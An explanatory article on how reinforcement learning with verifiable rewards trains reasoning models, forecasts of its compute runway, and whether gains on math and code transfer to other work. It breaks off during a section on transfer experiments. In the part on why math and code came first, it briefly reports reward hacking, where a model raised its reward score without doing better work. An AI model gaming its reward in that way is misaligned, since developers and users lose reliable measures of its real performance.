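# Does reinforcement learning on math and code carry over to other work? The assumption behind forecasts of continued AI progress

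## How reasoning models are trained and what a runway forecast estimates

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains AI systems by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Since late 2024, the developers of large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors) have put much of their effort into RL on mathematics and programming, where a program can score the attempts, and their models have improved fast. Many forecasters assume that this improvement will continue and spread to work no program can score, like writing an essay or choosing a research question. Whether that assumption is safe depends a good deal on how the training works.

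### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it produces an answer by drawing one token after another. Training changes the weights to improve those probabilities by some measure.

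In pretraining, the first stage, developers run an enormous quantity of text through the model and adjust its weights so that it predicts each next token more accurately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but mostly continues whatever text it receives.

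Post-training is what developers do to the base model afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect example answers and train the model to imitate them. This works well, but people must supply the examples, and imitation tends to keep the model near the level of those examples. RL requires only a score for the model's answer, not an example to imitate. For some years, the scores usually came from human preferences. People compared answers, and developers often trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.

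Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an openly published post-training recipe, introduced the term. In its setup, the model received 10 points if the program found its answer correct and none otherwise. The training set held roughly 30,000 prompts. Half were math problems, and the other half were instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required word count. RLVR therefore included tasks other than math and code from the start, though those two soon got most of the attention.

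### One step of training

The fullest public account of RLVR at scale comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model the company made by applying RL to a base model without SFT first.

In each training step, the model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The 16 answers differ because the model draws tokens at random. Each answer is a long stretch of reasoning (a "chain of thought") followed by a final result in a fixed format. A program grades all 512 answers. For a math problem, it compares the final result with the known solution; for a programming problem, it runs the code against prepared test cases. Answers also receive a reward for following the format. The reasoning itself is not graded, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right number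 scores as well as a clear one.

Next, the training algorithm compares each answer with the others in its own group of 16. If rᵢ is the reward of answer i and G is the size of the group, the group-relative advantage of that answer is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Finally the algorithm changes the weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage become less so. Two brakes keep this stable: a cap on how much a single update can gain from shifting the probabilities, and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

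If we ignore the format reward, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is nearly 4, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal, so a problem is useful for training only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes doesn't.

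Guo and colleagues ran 10,400 of these steps. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school competition, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer. It began to check its results and try alternative approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for either. Developers and journalists now use "reasoning model" for systems that have had this kind of training and write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

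Accuracy on one attempt is only one way to measure such a model. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts (papers usually write it pass@k). Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it on Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, with 164 hand-written problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. To get a stable estimate, the team drew n answers per problem, where n is at least N, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

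1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible N-answer batches that contain no correct answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) later extended the measure from code to every task with a verifiable reward, with N as high as 1,024, to test what a model can solve at all rather than what it solves on a typical try.

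Pass@N also matters for training, because with groups of 16, RLVR can learn from a hard problem only if at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will succeed at least once in about 15% of its groups. If its chance is one in a million, the problem is practically useless for training, however good the grader is.

### Why mathematics and code came first

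The DeepSeek run involved over five million graded answers (512 per step, 10,400 steps). A person who took one minute over each would need about 44 years of full-time work. A program grades them during training at very little cost and applies the same standard to every answer. Because grading is automated, the scale of the training depends mainly on how much computing power ("compute") a developer wants to use and on having enough problems.

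An early essay on reasoning models from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains the choice of subjects in much the same way. RL can in principle work on any task with a measurable outcome, but feedback is often slow or requires expertise. A robot arm may need several minutes to try to put a dish in a dishwasher, and judging a minute of footage can take a skilled editor. A proof-checking program, by contrast, can verify a mathematical proof automatically, and many attempts can run in parallel. The essay adds a second condition, that the pretraining data must already contain a lot of material relevant to the task. Otherwise the model's early attempts would almost never succeed, leaving almost nothing to reinforce. Math and code meet both conditions unusually well.

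Automatic grading also needs to be fast and reliable. Guo and colleagues did little large-scale RL on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long, and their model improved little on those benchmarks as a result. For writing, they had no reliable reward, so they used human-written examples and a learned reward model. They limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 steps of the final RL stage because the model tended to find ways to raise its reward score without doing better work. This is called reward hacking, and it is also a worry with LLM judges, the language models that developers now use to grade work that no program can grade.

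### The runway forecast of May 2025

A runway forecast estimates how long, or over how many further increases in compute, RL can keep producing fast gains. Josh You's May 2025 analysis for Epoch AI is a good example, partly because its logic is simple enough to check by hand.

The forecast starts from two growth rates. OpenAI had said that its reasoning model o3, which came four months after its predecessor o1, used ten times as much training compute. You took the figure to mean compute for the reasoning stage alone, since OpenAI's chart would make little sense otherwise. That suggests reasoning compute was growing about tenfold every few months, while total training compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. Reasoning training is part of that total, so once it makes up most of the compute, its growth has to slow to the total's rate.

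How soon that happens depends on the starting gap, for which the public evidence was poor. The best-documented case was DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, which scored about as well as o1. Its RL stage took an estimated 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used to measure compute) and cost around $1 million. A comparable model from the chip company Nvidia took about 10²³. The largest training runs of the time exceeded 10²⁶, roughly 170 times the DeepSeek-R1 figure and 1,000 times the Nvidia one. Similarly, Epoch AI's later article *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that, until the new methods arrived, most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it.

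If reasoning compute starts at 1/G of total compute and grows tenfold every m months, while the total grows fourfold a year, the two meet after t months, where 10^(t/m) = G × 4^(t/12). You's estimate for m was three to five months.

| Growth of reasoning compute | Starting gap of 100-fold | Starting gap of 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every 3 months | 7 months | 11 months |
| Tenfold every 4 months | 10 months | 15 months |
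| Tenfold every 5 months | 13 months | 20 months |

In the middle row of the table, reasoning compute grows about 316-fold in ten months and total compute about 3.2-fold, which closes a 100-fold gap. A starting gap ten times as wide adds only five months, so the forecast could give a fairly definite date even though the starting gap was so uncertain. Epoch AI put the slowdown "within a year or so" for any gap below 1,000-fold. That fits most of the table, though the slowest case takes 20 months. The true date could also have been earlier. If o1 used about as much compute as R1, then o3, which used ten times as much as o1, was already within twentyfold of the frontier, and the crossing was four to eight months away.

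The slowdown matters because, in the curves OpenAI and DeepSeek had published, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in reasoning compute. Growing tenfold every four months gives three such increases a year, while growing fourfold a year gives 0.6 of one. If compute alone drove the gains, they would come about five times more slowly after the crossing than before it. But other things drive them too, and Epoch AI allowed that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress up to then, in which case fast improvement could outlast fast growth in compute.

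This forecast rested on one comparison between two OpenAI models and a few outside estimates. Another tenfold increase soon followed. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Later forecasts used the same reasoning but gave later dates. In September 2025 Epoch AI thought the current growth rates could not last "much more than a year", and in early 2026 the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* said the rapid growth of RL would probably not last much more than another year. The date may have moved because the gap was wider than it looked or because RL compute grew more slowly than tenfold every four months, but developers publish too little about their RL compute for outsiders to tell. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped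 up with the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures.

The May 2025 analysis came with two caveats unrelated to the supply of chips. The first is that RL needs difficult problems with checkable answers, and it may be hard to find, write or generate enough different ones. Under the advantage formula, problems that the model always solves contribute nothing to training, and their number grows as the model improves. Developers therefore need a steady supply of harder problems to keep the training going, and a tenfold increase in compute helps much less if it is used to repeat old ones.

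Epoch AI also considered it "highly uncertain" how well reasoning training generalizes to "fuzzier domains outside math and coding". The published scaling curves came from competition mathematics and similar tasks. Forecasters can extend them to estimate how much a model will improve at such problems, but the curves contain no data on legal briefs or research plans. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), much of developers' effort since o1 and o3 has gone into applying RL to new domains, rather than pushing it as far as possible in math and coding.

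## Why the forecasts depend on transfer

A forecast that RL will keep AI improving fast, for years and across most kinds of work, rests on four premises:

1. The compute that developers spend on RL, or the efficiency with which they use it, can keep growing.
2. More RL keeps making models better at the kinds of task they train on.
3. Those gains also reach work the models don't train on, or developers find a way to train on that work directly.
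4. That work matters to the outcome in question, such as economic growth or the automation of AI research.

The runway estimate in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* is mostly about premise 1. Developers are trying to make that premise true. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) described them as "laser focused" on scaling compute for RL. Toby Ord's *How well does RL scale?* raises a doubt. In Ord's example, RL made a model somewhat better at a fixed length of reasoning. It also let the model make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long, and the extra length accounted for much more of the gain. Unlike a training run, which developers pay for once, a long chain of thought costs money every time the model answers, so gains of this kind are expensive to keep extending.

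On premise 2, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research predicted very long time horizons in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Greenblatt expected the 50% time horizon to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need little original thinking, but put the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%. The two forecasts are consistent if a model can complete enormous checkable projects but still can't do a good part of AI research.

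So premise 3 can fail while premises 1 and 2 hold. Matthew Barnett predicted roughly this in Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* (2025). He gave about a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would prove or disprove arbitrary mathematical statements more reliably than top human mathematicians, but he expected agents that can reliably operate a computer to arrive significantly later. He also didn't expect reasoning models to fully automate AI research within a few years, because much of that research needs feedback from experiments. If he is right, math scores will keep rising, and anyone who treats them as a measure of AI in general will overestimate its progress in the rest of the economy.

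Premise 4 has critics too, who think that progress on checkable tasks could be enough by itself.

### Two ways for the gains to spread

Premise 3 can be met through either transfer or domain expansion. Transfer is a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another kind, and it can be negative. Domain expansion means making new kinds of work directly trainable by finding a usable reward for them. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner asks about domain expansion when she asks where else, beyond math and coding, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems. She asks about transfer when she asks how far gains in the automatically graded areas spill over into other tasks.

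Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued that AI can keep advancing rapidly only if at least one of two things goes quite well: spillover from math and code to other skills, or the development of graders for other work. If spillover is strong, developers can keep scaling math and code, and other skills will improve without being trained directly. If spillover is weak but developers can build a grader for nearly anything, they can train on nearly anything, and it hardly matters that training on geometry doesn't improve a model's contract law. A forecast can also assume a modest amount of both.

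Outsiders often struggle to tell whether domain expansion or transfer produced a given improvement. Toner's example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said it had trained the system with RL on new browsing tasks. That could mean OpenAI had expanded RL to a new domain by finding a way to grade web research at scale. Or a small amount of browsing practice may have been enough because the underlying model, o3, had already learned so much from math and code. OpenAI hadn't published enough for Toner or anyone else outside the company to tell which explanation was right.

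She guessed that developers would find automatic rewards for some further domains, though these would make up a small part of what people want AI to do. The resulting models would then generalize well enough to become excellent at many other things from small, hand-made training sets, perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples per domain. She left open how broad a "domain" would be, which makes a large difference to the cost. One set of examples might cover all of a personal assistant's work, or developers might need separate sets for booking flights and scheduling meetings.

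Extending RL to each new domain costs money because it requires new environments. An RL environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and a way to grade the result. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt supposes that a leading AI company spends a twentieth of its budget, or about $1 billion, on environments. That would buy 10 million environments at $100 each (about an hour of a decent software engineer's time) or 100,000 at $10,000 each. Training on one hard software task might cost $10 to $1,000 in compute, so it is reasonable to spend a similar amount on the environment. Greenblatt concludes that better environments will drive a good deal of progress but probably won't push it above the existing trend, because developers have been improving their environments all along and the trend already includes the effect.

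Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, is more pessimistic about what this money buys. Reed cites the company Mechanize, which sells environments and describes each one as a week's work by one engineer to fix one observed failure in a leading model. At Greenblatt's $100 an hour, a week costs about $4,000, so $1 billion would pay for 250,000 such fixes. Reed argues that developers wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time if the models generalized well. Reed also thinks that the necessary data doesn't exist for most work. The internet has an enormous amount of code, but for negotiating or running a company it mostly has commentary and advice. In Reed's view, simulations can't fill the gap because they would have to include the preferences of customers and voters, which nobody knows until those people act. That leaves practice in the real economy, which is still domain expansion but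 can go only as fast as the economy does.

A grader alone may not be enough either. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks why models had improved so slowly at using ordinary computer programs, even though it is easy to check results such as whether an order went through. He suggests that part of the answer is that a domain also has to be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of the model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Each can work on its own copy of a software project, but a real online shop will block a thousand bots at its checkout. Developers can build imitation websites instead, at considerable expense, but they can't replicate something like an election campaign.

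More hopefully, some work may look untrainable only because models are still bad at it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) describes a test in which 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each tried three times to reproduce an AI safety experiment. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 would have failed a pass-or-fail test, but scoring the attempts against a list of 14 requirements revealed steady improvement from GPT-3.5 onward. The earliest attempts were so poor that a grader could barely have distinguished between them, so RL on this task would have looked hopeless in 2023. If this is common, the trainable share of work grows as models improve. But this is a single task made largely of code, so it is weak evidence about work where experts disagree over what the requirements should be.

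### A toy calculation

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose developers can train directly on a share s of all tasks, and each scale-up of RL adds g percentage points to the success rate on those. Every other task gains r times as much, where r is the transfer ratio. The average gain over all tasks is

g × (s + (1 − s) × r)

Let g be 10 points and s be 30%. With a transfer ratio of 0.1, the average gain is 3.7 points, and most of it comes from the trained tasks. With a ratio of 0.6, it is 7.2 points. If the ratio stays at 0.1 but developers make 60% of tasks trainable, it is 6.4 points. Doubling the trainable share therefore raises the average about as much as increasing the transfer ratio from 0.1 to nearly 0.5, so a forecast can rely on either. Negative transfer reduces the average gain, to 1.6 points at a ratio of −0.2 with 30% of tasks trainable.

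An average can mislead, though, because most jobs involve several kinds of task. Suppose a model starts with a 50% success rate on every task and goes through four scale-ups. Its success rate rises to 90% on trained tasks but, with a transfer ratio of 0.1, to only 54% on the others. Suppose the model then takes on a job of ten tasks, in the same proportions as in the economy, where any one failure makes the whole job fail and failures are independent.

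| Assumptions | Average gain per scale-up | Average success after four scale-ups | Chance of finishing the ten-task job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% trainable, transfer ratio 0.1 | 3.7 points | 65% | 1% |
| 30% trainable, transfer ratio 0.6 | 7.2 points | 79% | 9% |
| 60% trainable, transfer ratio 0.1 | 6.4 points | 76% | 5% |

In the top row, the model succeeds at about two thirds of tasks but has only a 1.0% chance of finishing the job. Raising its success rate on each of the three trained tasks by ten points, to 100%, would increase that chance to 1.3%. A ten-point gain on each of the seven other tasks would increase it to 3.2%. The bottom two rows have similar average success rates, but the high-transfer model is nearly twice as likely to finish the job because none of its tasks has a much lower success rate than the others.

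Real jobs are more forgiving, because workers notice mistakes and try again, and a person can take over the parts AI does badly. Even so, in the economic model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the benefit of automating one step depends on whether AI can also handle the neighboring steps, so that a whole stretch of work runs without handing over to a person. Improving a single step may bring little benefit until AI is good enough to make automating longer stretches worthwhile. A forecast that RL will automate whole jobs therefore requires stronger transfer, or RL training in more domains, than a forecast that only average scores will rise.

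### What people predicted in 2024 and 2025

The argument about transfer began almost as soon as OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In November 2024 Aidan McLaughlin wrote in *The Problem with Reasoners* that such models "do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training". McLaughlin argued that RL works where rewards are clear and frequent, which they aren't in most of life. OpenAI's results seemed to support this: o1-preview did worse than the ordinary model GPT-4o at personal writing and no better at editing text, though it cost six times as much. McLaughlin also asked DeepSeek's new reasoning model and an ordinary model for a haiku, and could not tell from their reasoning which was which. McLaughlin predicted that if developers built only better reasoners and stopped building larger models, AI would stay at the level of GPT-4 in corporate strategy, philosophy and feedback on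 essays.

A haiku is weak evidence, and the writing results came from the first models of their kind. McLaughlin had a better argument, based on a remark by Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, the group behind Tulu 3. Lambert had said that a model's scores on normal evaluations "totally tanked" during RL.

Lambert nevertheless expected the gains to carry over. *Why reasoning models will generalize*, published on Interconnects in early 2025, starts from the idea that a chain of thought suits the way language models work. It lets them handle a problem in small pieces, keep intermediate results in view and spend more computation on the harder parts, which is useful in any subject. Lambert forecast that within three years reasoning models would be superhuman in domains with checkable answers and well ahead of ordinary models at their best in many domains without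 such answers, though often at a higher cost. Lambert expected "ample evidence" by the end of 2025.

Some of Lambert's early evidence was weaker than it looked. DeepSeek-R1 ranked near the top of a creative writing leaderboard, but DeepSeek had also trained it directly on writing, so the ranking can't be attributed entirely to training on math and code. Lambert also pointed to OpenAI's success in training models to reason about safety rules. That training used a language model to grade each answer against the rules, so it is a better example of domain expansion than of transfer.

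That same January, Chris Barber's *Will Scaling Reasoning Models Like o3 and R1 Unlock Superhuman Reasoning?* (2025) presented answers from 13 researchers and commentators, including Lambert. Barber asked whether scaled-up reasoning models would reason well across most logic-based tasks, generalize somewhat but perhaps need retraining for each domain, or hardly generalize at all. Nobody flatly chose the last option. Several, including Karthik Narasimhan, a co-author of the original GPT paper, expected some transfer plus specialized training. Ross Taylor, who had led reasoning research at Meta, thought general reasoning would come fairly quickly once models could check work across domains. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen expected less transfer the more developers concentrated on a few domains like coding. Jacob Buckman, the founder of Manifest AI, said only experiments could settle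 the question.

The range is wide, and it would probably have been wider if Barber had asked about more than logic-based tasks. Even the most optimistic answer left open whether a model would get better at writing an essay or choosing a research project.

Lambert's deadline passed without agreement. In a December 2025 year-in-review post on the blog gleech, Gavin Leech wrote that generalization to tasks without a verifier "remains unclear even after two years of trying". Leech thought models had improved at some of the things developers explicitly optimized, but not hugely at everything else. Domain expansion without much transfer would produce the same pattern. In June 2026 Dwarkesh still called the extent of generalization an open empirical question.

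## What makes a task easy or hard to verify

Domain expansion works only where developers can check the new work, and people use "verifiable" to mean several things. It can mean that a task has a definite answer, so informed people would agree on whether a result is right. It can also mean that a program can check the result, that the developer can check it during training cheaply enough for millions of attempts, or that the model can check it while working, with the tools and information it has at the time. Many coding tasks have all four properties, which is probably why people don't distinguish between them.

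### Hard cases

Toner uses two examples to distinguish tasks that have a definite answer from tasks that are easy to check. A proposed series of chemical reactions either produces the intended substance or it doesn't, but someone has to run the reactions to find out. Writing a poem under formal constraints has no single correct answer, but it is easy to check whether a poem meets them. The poem is therefore much better suited to RL than the synthesis, although a dreadful poem can meet every constraint.

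In competition mathematics, the developer can check answers in a way the model can't. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes coding tasks that come with their own tests from math problems that need privileged information, the answer key. The developer has the key during training, but a model given a new problem later doesn't have one and can only go over its own reasoning.

A program can confirm that a case cited in a legal analysis exists, but competent lawyers may disagree about whether the argument is good. An LLM judge can grade the argument, but, as Toner notes, its grades aren't guaranteed to track expert opinion. A research plan may be even harder to verify. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that even peer review often can't determine how much an idea matters, and that only years of influence on other work can. Developers can't wait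 that long to reward a model in training.

| Task | Definite answer? | Can a program check it? | Can the developer check it in training? | Can the model check it while working? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that comes with tests | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competition math problem | Yes | Yes, with the answer key | Yes | Only by reviewing its reasoning |
| Chemical synthesis | Yes | No | Only by slow, costly experiment | Not without a laboratory |
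| Poem under formal constraints | No | Yes, for the constraints | Yes, for the constraints | Yes, for the constraints |
| Legal analysis | Often not | Only details such as citations | Only with experts or an LLM judge | Only in part |
| Long-term research plan | Perhaps, years later | No | Only by guessing at its worth | No |

### The generation–verification gap

When no program can check the work, developers hope that a language model can judge it better than the model can produce it. People often can. Toner, for example, is a terrible designer but can tell a professional logo from an amateur one. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap.

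Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave it a precise definition. A model writes many answers, grades them itself and keeps the ones it grades highly. Then

gap = (accuracy of the answers it keeps) − (accuracy of all its answers)

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and, when judging its own answers, accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones. The kept answers are 64% accurate, a gap of 24 points over the original 40%, so training on them could improve the model without an outside grader. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero and it would have nothing to learn from the kept answers.

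On two sets of math problems, Song and colleagues found no positive gap in the smallest models with nearly any grading method, even though those models solved some of the problems. In larger models, the gap relative to the room for improvement grew with pretraining compute under some methods, but a few rounds of self-training eliminated it. Most models also gained nothing on information retrieval or on reasoning problems beyond their abilities. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes at which a gap appeared are out of date, but the results are a reason not to assume that every task has a gap.

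One explanation for the gap comes from the theory of computation. Solving a sudoku means searching through many candidates, while checking a finished grid is trivial. The P versus NP question is whether some clever method can always avoid such a search. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to language models, where computing the probability of a given answer is easy but finding the most probable answer can be intractable.

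This explanation only covers problems that someone can state precisely. A commenter on Wentworth's LessWrong post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives the example of choosing the fridge that is best by one's own long-term values. That choice is hard to verify because nobody can write down the test.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, treat computation, factual recall and aesthetic judgment as separate cases. They trained eight open models on invented facts, and the models learned to recognize a fact before they could state it. After further training on changed answers, the models stated the new answers but accepted both old and new as correct. If such a model were used as a judge, it could reward answers it would no longer give.

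The gap is much harder to measure for aesthetic work, because nobody has an objective score to compare the judge with. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that the gap should be especially wide there, since a writer has to find something both good and new, while a reader only has to recognize it. But the reader's verdict is approximate, so selecting stories by it should raise their average quality without guaranteeing that any particular story is good.

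### Wei's claim about training

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, claims that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make training easier:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
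- many checks can run at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks quality;
- the check can rank solutions as better or worse.

The last condition helps with the problem, described earlier, that a group of 16 failed attempts provides no training signal. If the check can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, the group does provide one.

These conditions concern how hard a task is to check, not whether checking it is easier than doing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, but a computer can do either instantly. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei also points out that developers can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance.

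Wei's evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Wei acknowledges, a benchmark that is hard to verify is unlikely to become popular. The record would therefore look much the same even if AI were improving quickly at hard-to-verify work. The claim is still plausible for direct training, given how RLVR works. Wei also expects AI to become much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others, which follows only if transfer is limited.

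### Why a cheap check helps twice

Wei's conditions are about training. In the Redwood Research post that predicted very long time horizons, Greenblatt argues that easy checking also helps when the finished model is used. The model can write a set of tests, run its program against them, fix whatever fails and continue. A bad decision usually does little lasting damage because a test exposes it. On other kinds of work, models make similar mistakes and often fail to detect them.

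Greenblatt sorts tasks into three levels:

1. software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, for the developer and the model alike;
2. tasks that the developer can readily check for training, but that the model can't easily check for itself;
3. tasks that are harder to check at all.

Greenblatt's impression is that the gap between levels 1 and 2 is much larger than the gap between levels 2 and 3. If so, adding training rewards in new domains would help much less than the results in software suggest. A reward for legal analysis, for example, might move it from level 3 to level 2, but the model still couldn't test its own arguments as it wrote them.

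The size of the advantage at level 1 depends on the task. Greenblatt estimated in early 2026 that the 50% time horizon on tasks needing few new ideas was about 20 times as long as on the test suite of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about 4 and thought that well over 100 was plausible. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's suite at about 12 hours. Twenty times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks. Greenblatt's own range for the best public models was a month to several years.

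The estimate is based on demonstrations and personal trials, and it assumes a 50% success rate. At a 90% success rate, Greenblatt expected horizons of hours or days even at the end of 2026. In the trials, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on software projects that would take a person years. On an AI research task that was just as easy to check but needed good ideas, they made roughly a week's progress at best.

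Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, offers a more systematic test. A model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code and match its output on tests, some of them hidden. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251, a job that Epoch AI thinks would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The model had probably seen some of the benchmark's original programs in pretraining, but models also succeeded on several that they showed no sign of having memorized. But The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led at release with only 56%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks.

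These long horizons may also be due to how easy such projects are to divide, as a commenter pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of the Redwood Research post. Someone who knows little about the project can pick one failing test, fix the problem and leave, so a large team could finish the job even if each person stayed only a few days. Measured by how long each person would have to stay, the horizon might be a few days or a week. The commenter therefore expected less impressive results on work that is hard to delegate in this way. Greenblatt broadly agreed, but replied that even a one-week horizon of this kind could speed up AI research a lot.

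### When good test results hide bad work

A model's code can pass tests and still not be good enough to use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the developers' tests, which the agent never saw, 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged that none could be merged into the project without substantial extra work.

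Only four of the 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and one still had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that fixing such an attempt would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a typical task took its original developer. Four cases can't establish much, because even if half of all test-passing code were good enough to merge, four failures in a row would happen about 6% of the time.

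METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is stronger evidence. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Five models released up to late 2025 wrote the changes to address 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to grade fixes to real software. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

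That figure allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. On this scale, the models' approval rate was about 24 percentage points lower than their pass rate on the automatic tests. Some rejections were about style, but others were for code that didn't fix the problem or broke something else. The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems.

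The gap between maintainers' scores and test scores would matter more for forecasts if it were growing. Maintainers' scores did rise more slowly, by 9.6 points a year, but most of that difference in growth disappears when METR counts only models that led the field at release. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the improvement was mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure. This could be transfer, or Anthropic could have trained for quality directly.

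Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests for one particular change, and these can fail a different solution that also works. Under RL, such a test would train a model to avoid that solution.

Better checks exist, but they are expensive. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers defined what they would merge into their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. At $100 an hour, each task would cost more than $4,000. The grading combines tests with written criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that failing any "blocker" criterion reduces the score to zero. Cognition says its benchmark wrongly passes bad code 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark.

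Models could write such checks for much less money, but the generation–verification gap no longer helps here, because writing a check is a kind of generation. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites evidence that models' grading criteria are much worse than those written by people, and that the weakness is in writing the criteria rather than applying them. It also cites several studies in which model-written tests were too weak or too poorly targeted to be reliable.

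## What training experiments show about transfer between domains

Outsiders can rarely separate transfer from domain expansion in a commercial product like Deep Research. Academic groups can do so by training a smaller, open model on one subject and testing it on others. Several groups have done this since 2025, and they disagree about how much transfers.

### Training on math alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 open reasoning models on 12 benchmarks. Four benchmarks covered math, four covered other reasoning (such as programming, science questions and planning), and four covered what the team called non-reasoning tasks (such as following instructions). Most models that did well at math failed to carry their gains over to the other two groups. Gains transferred more in models trained with reinforcement learning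 (RL) than in those trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), regardless of model size or family.

The team measured this with a Transferability Index. For each group of benchmarks g, they averaged the relative gains over the base model:

ΔR_g = average over the benchmarks in g of (new score − base score) / base score

The index for a group is then

TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math

A value of 100 means the group's relative gain was as large as math's, and a negative value means the group got worse.

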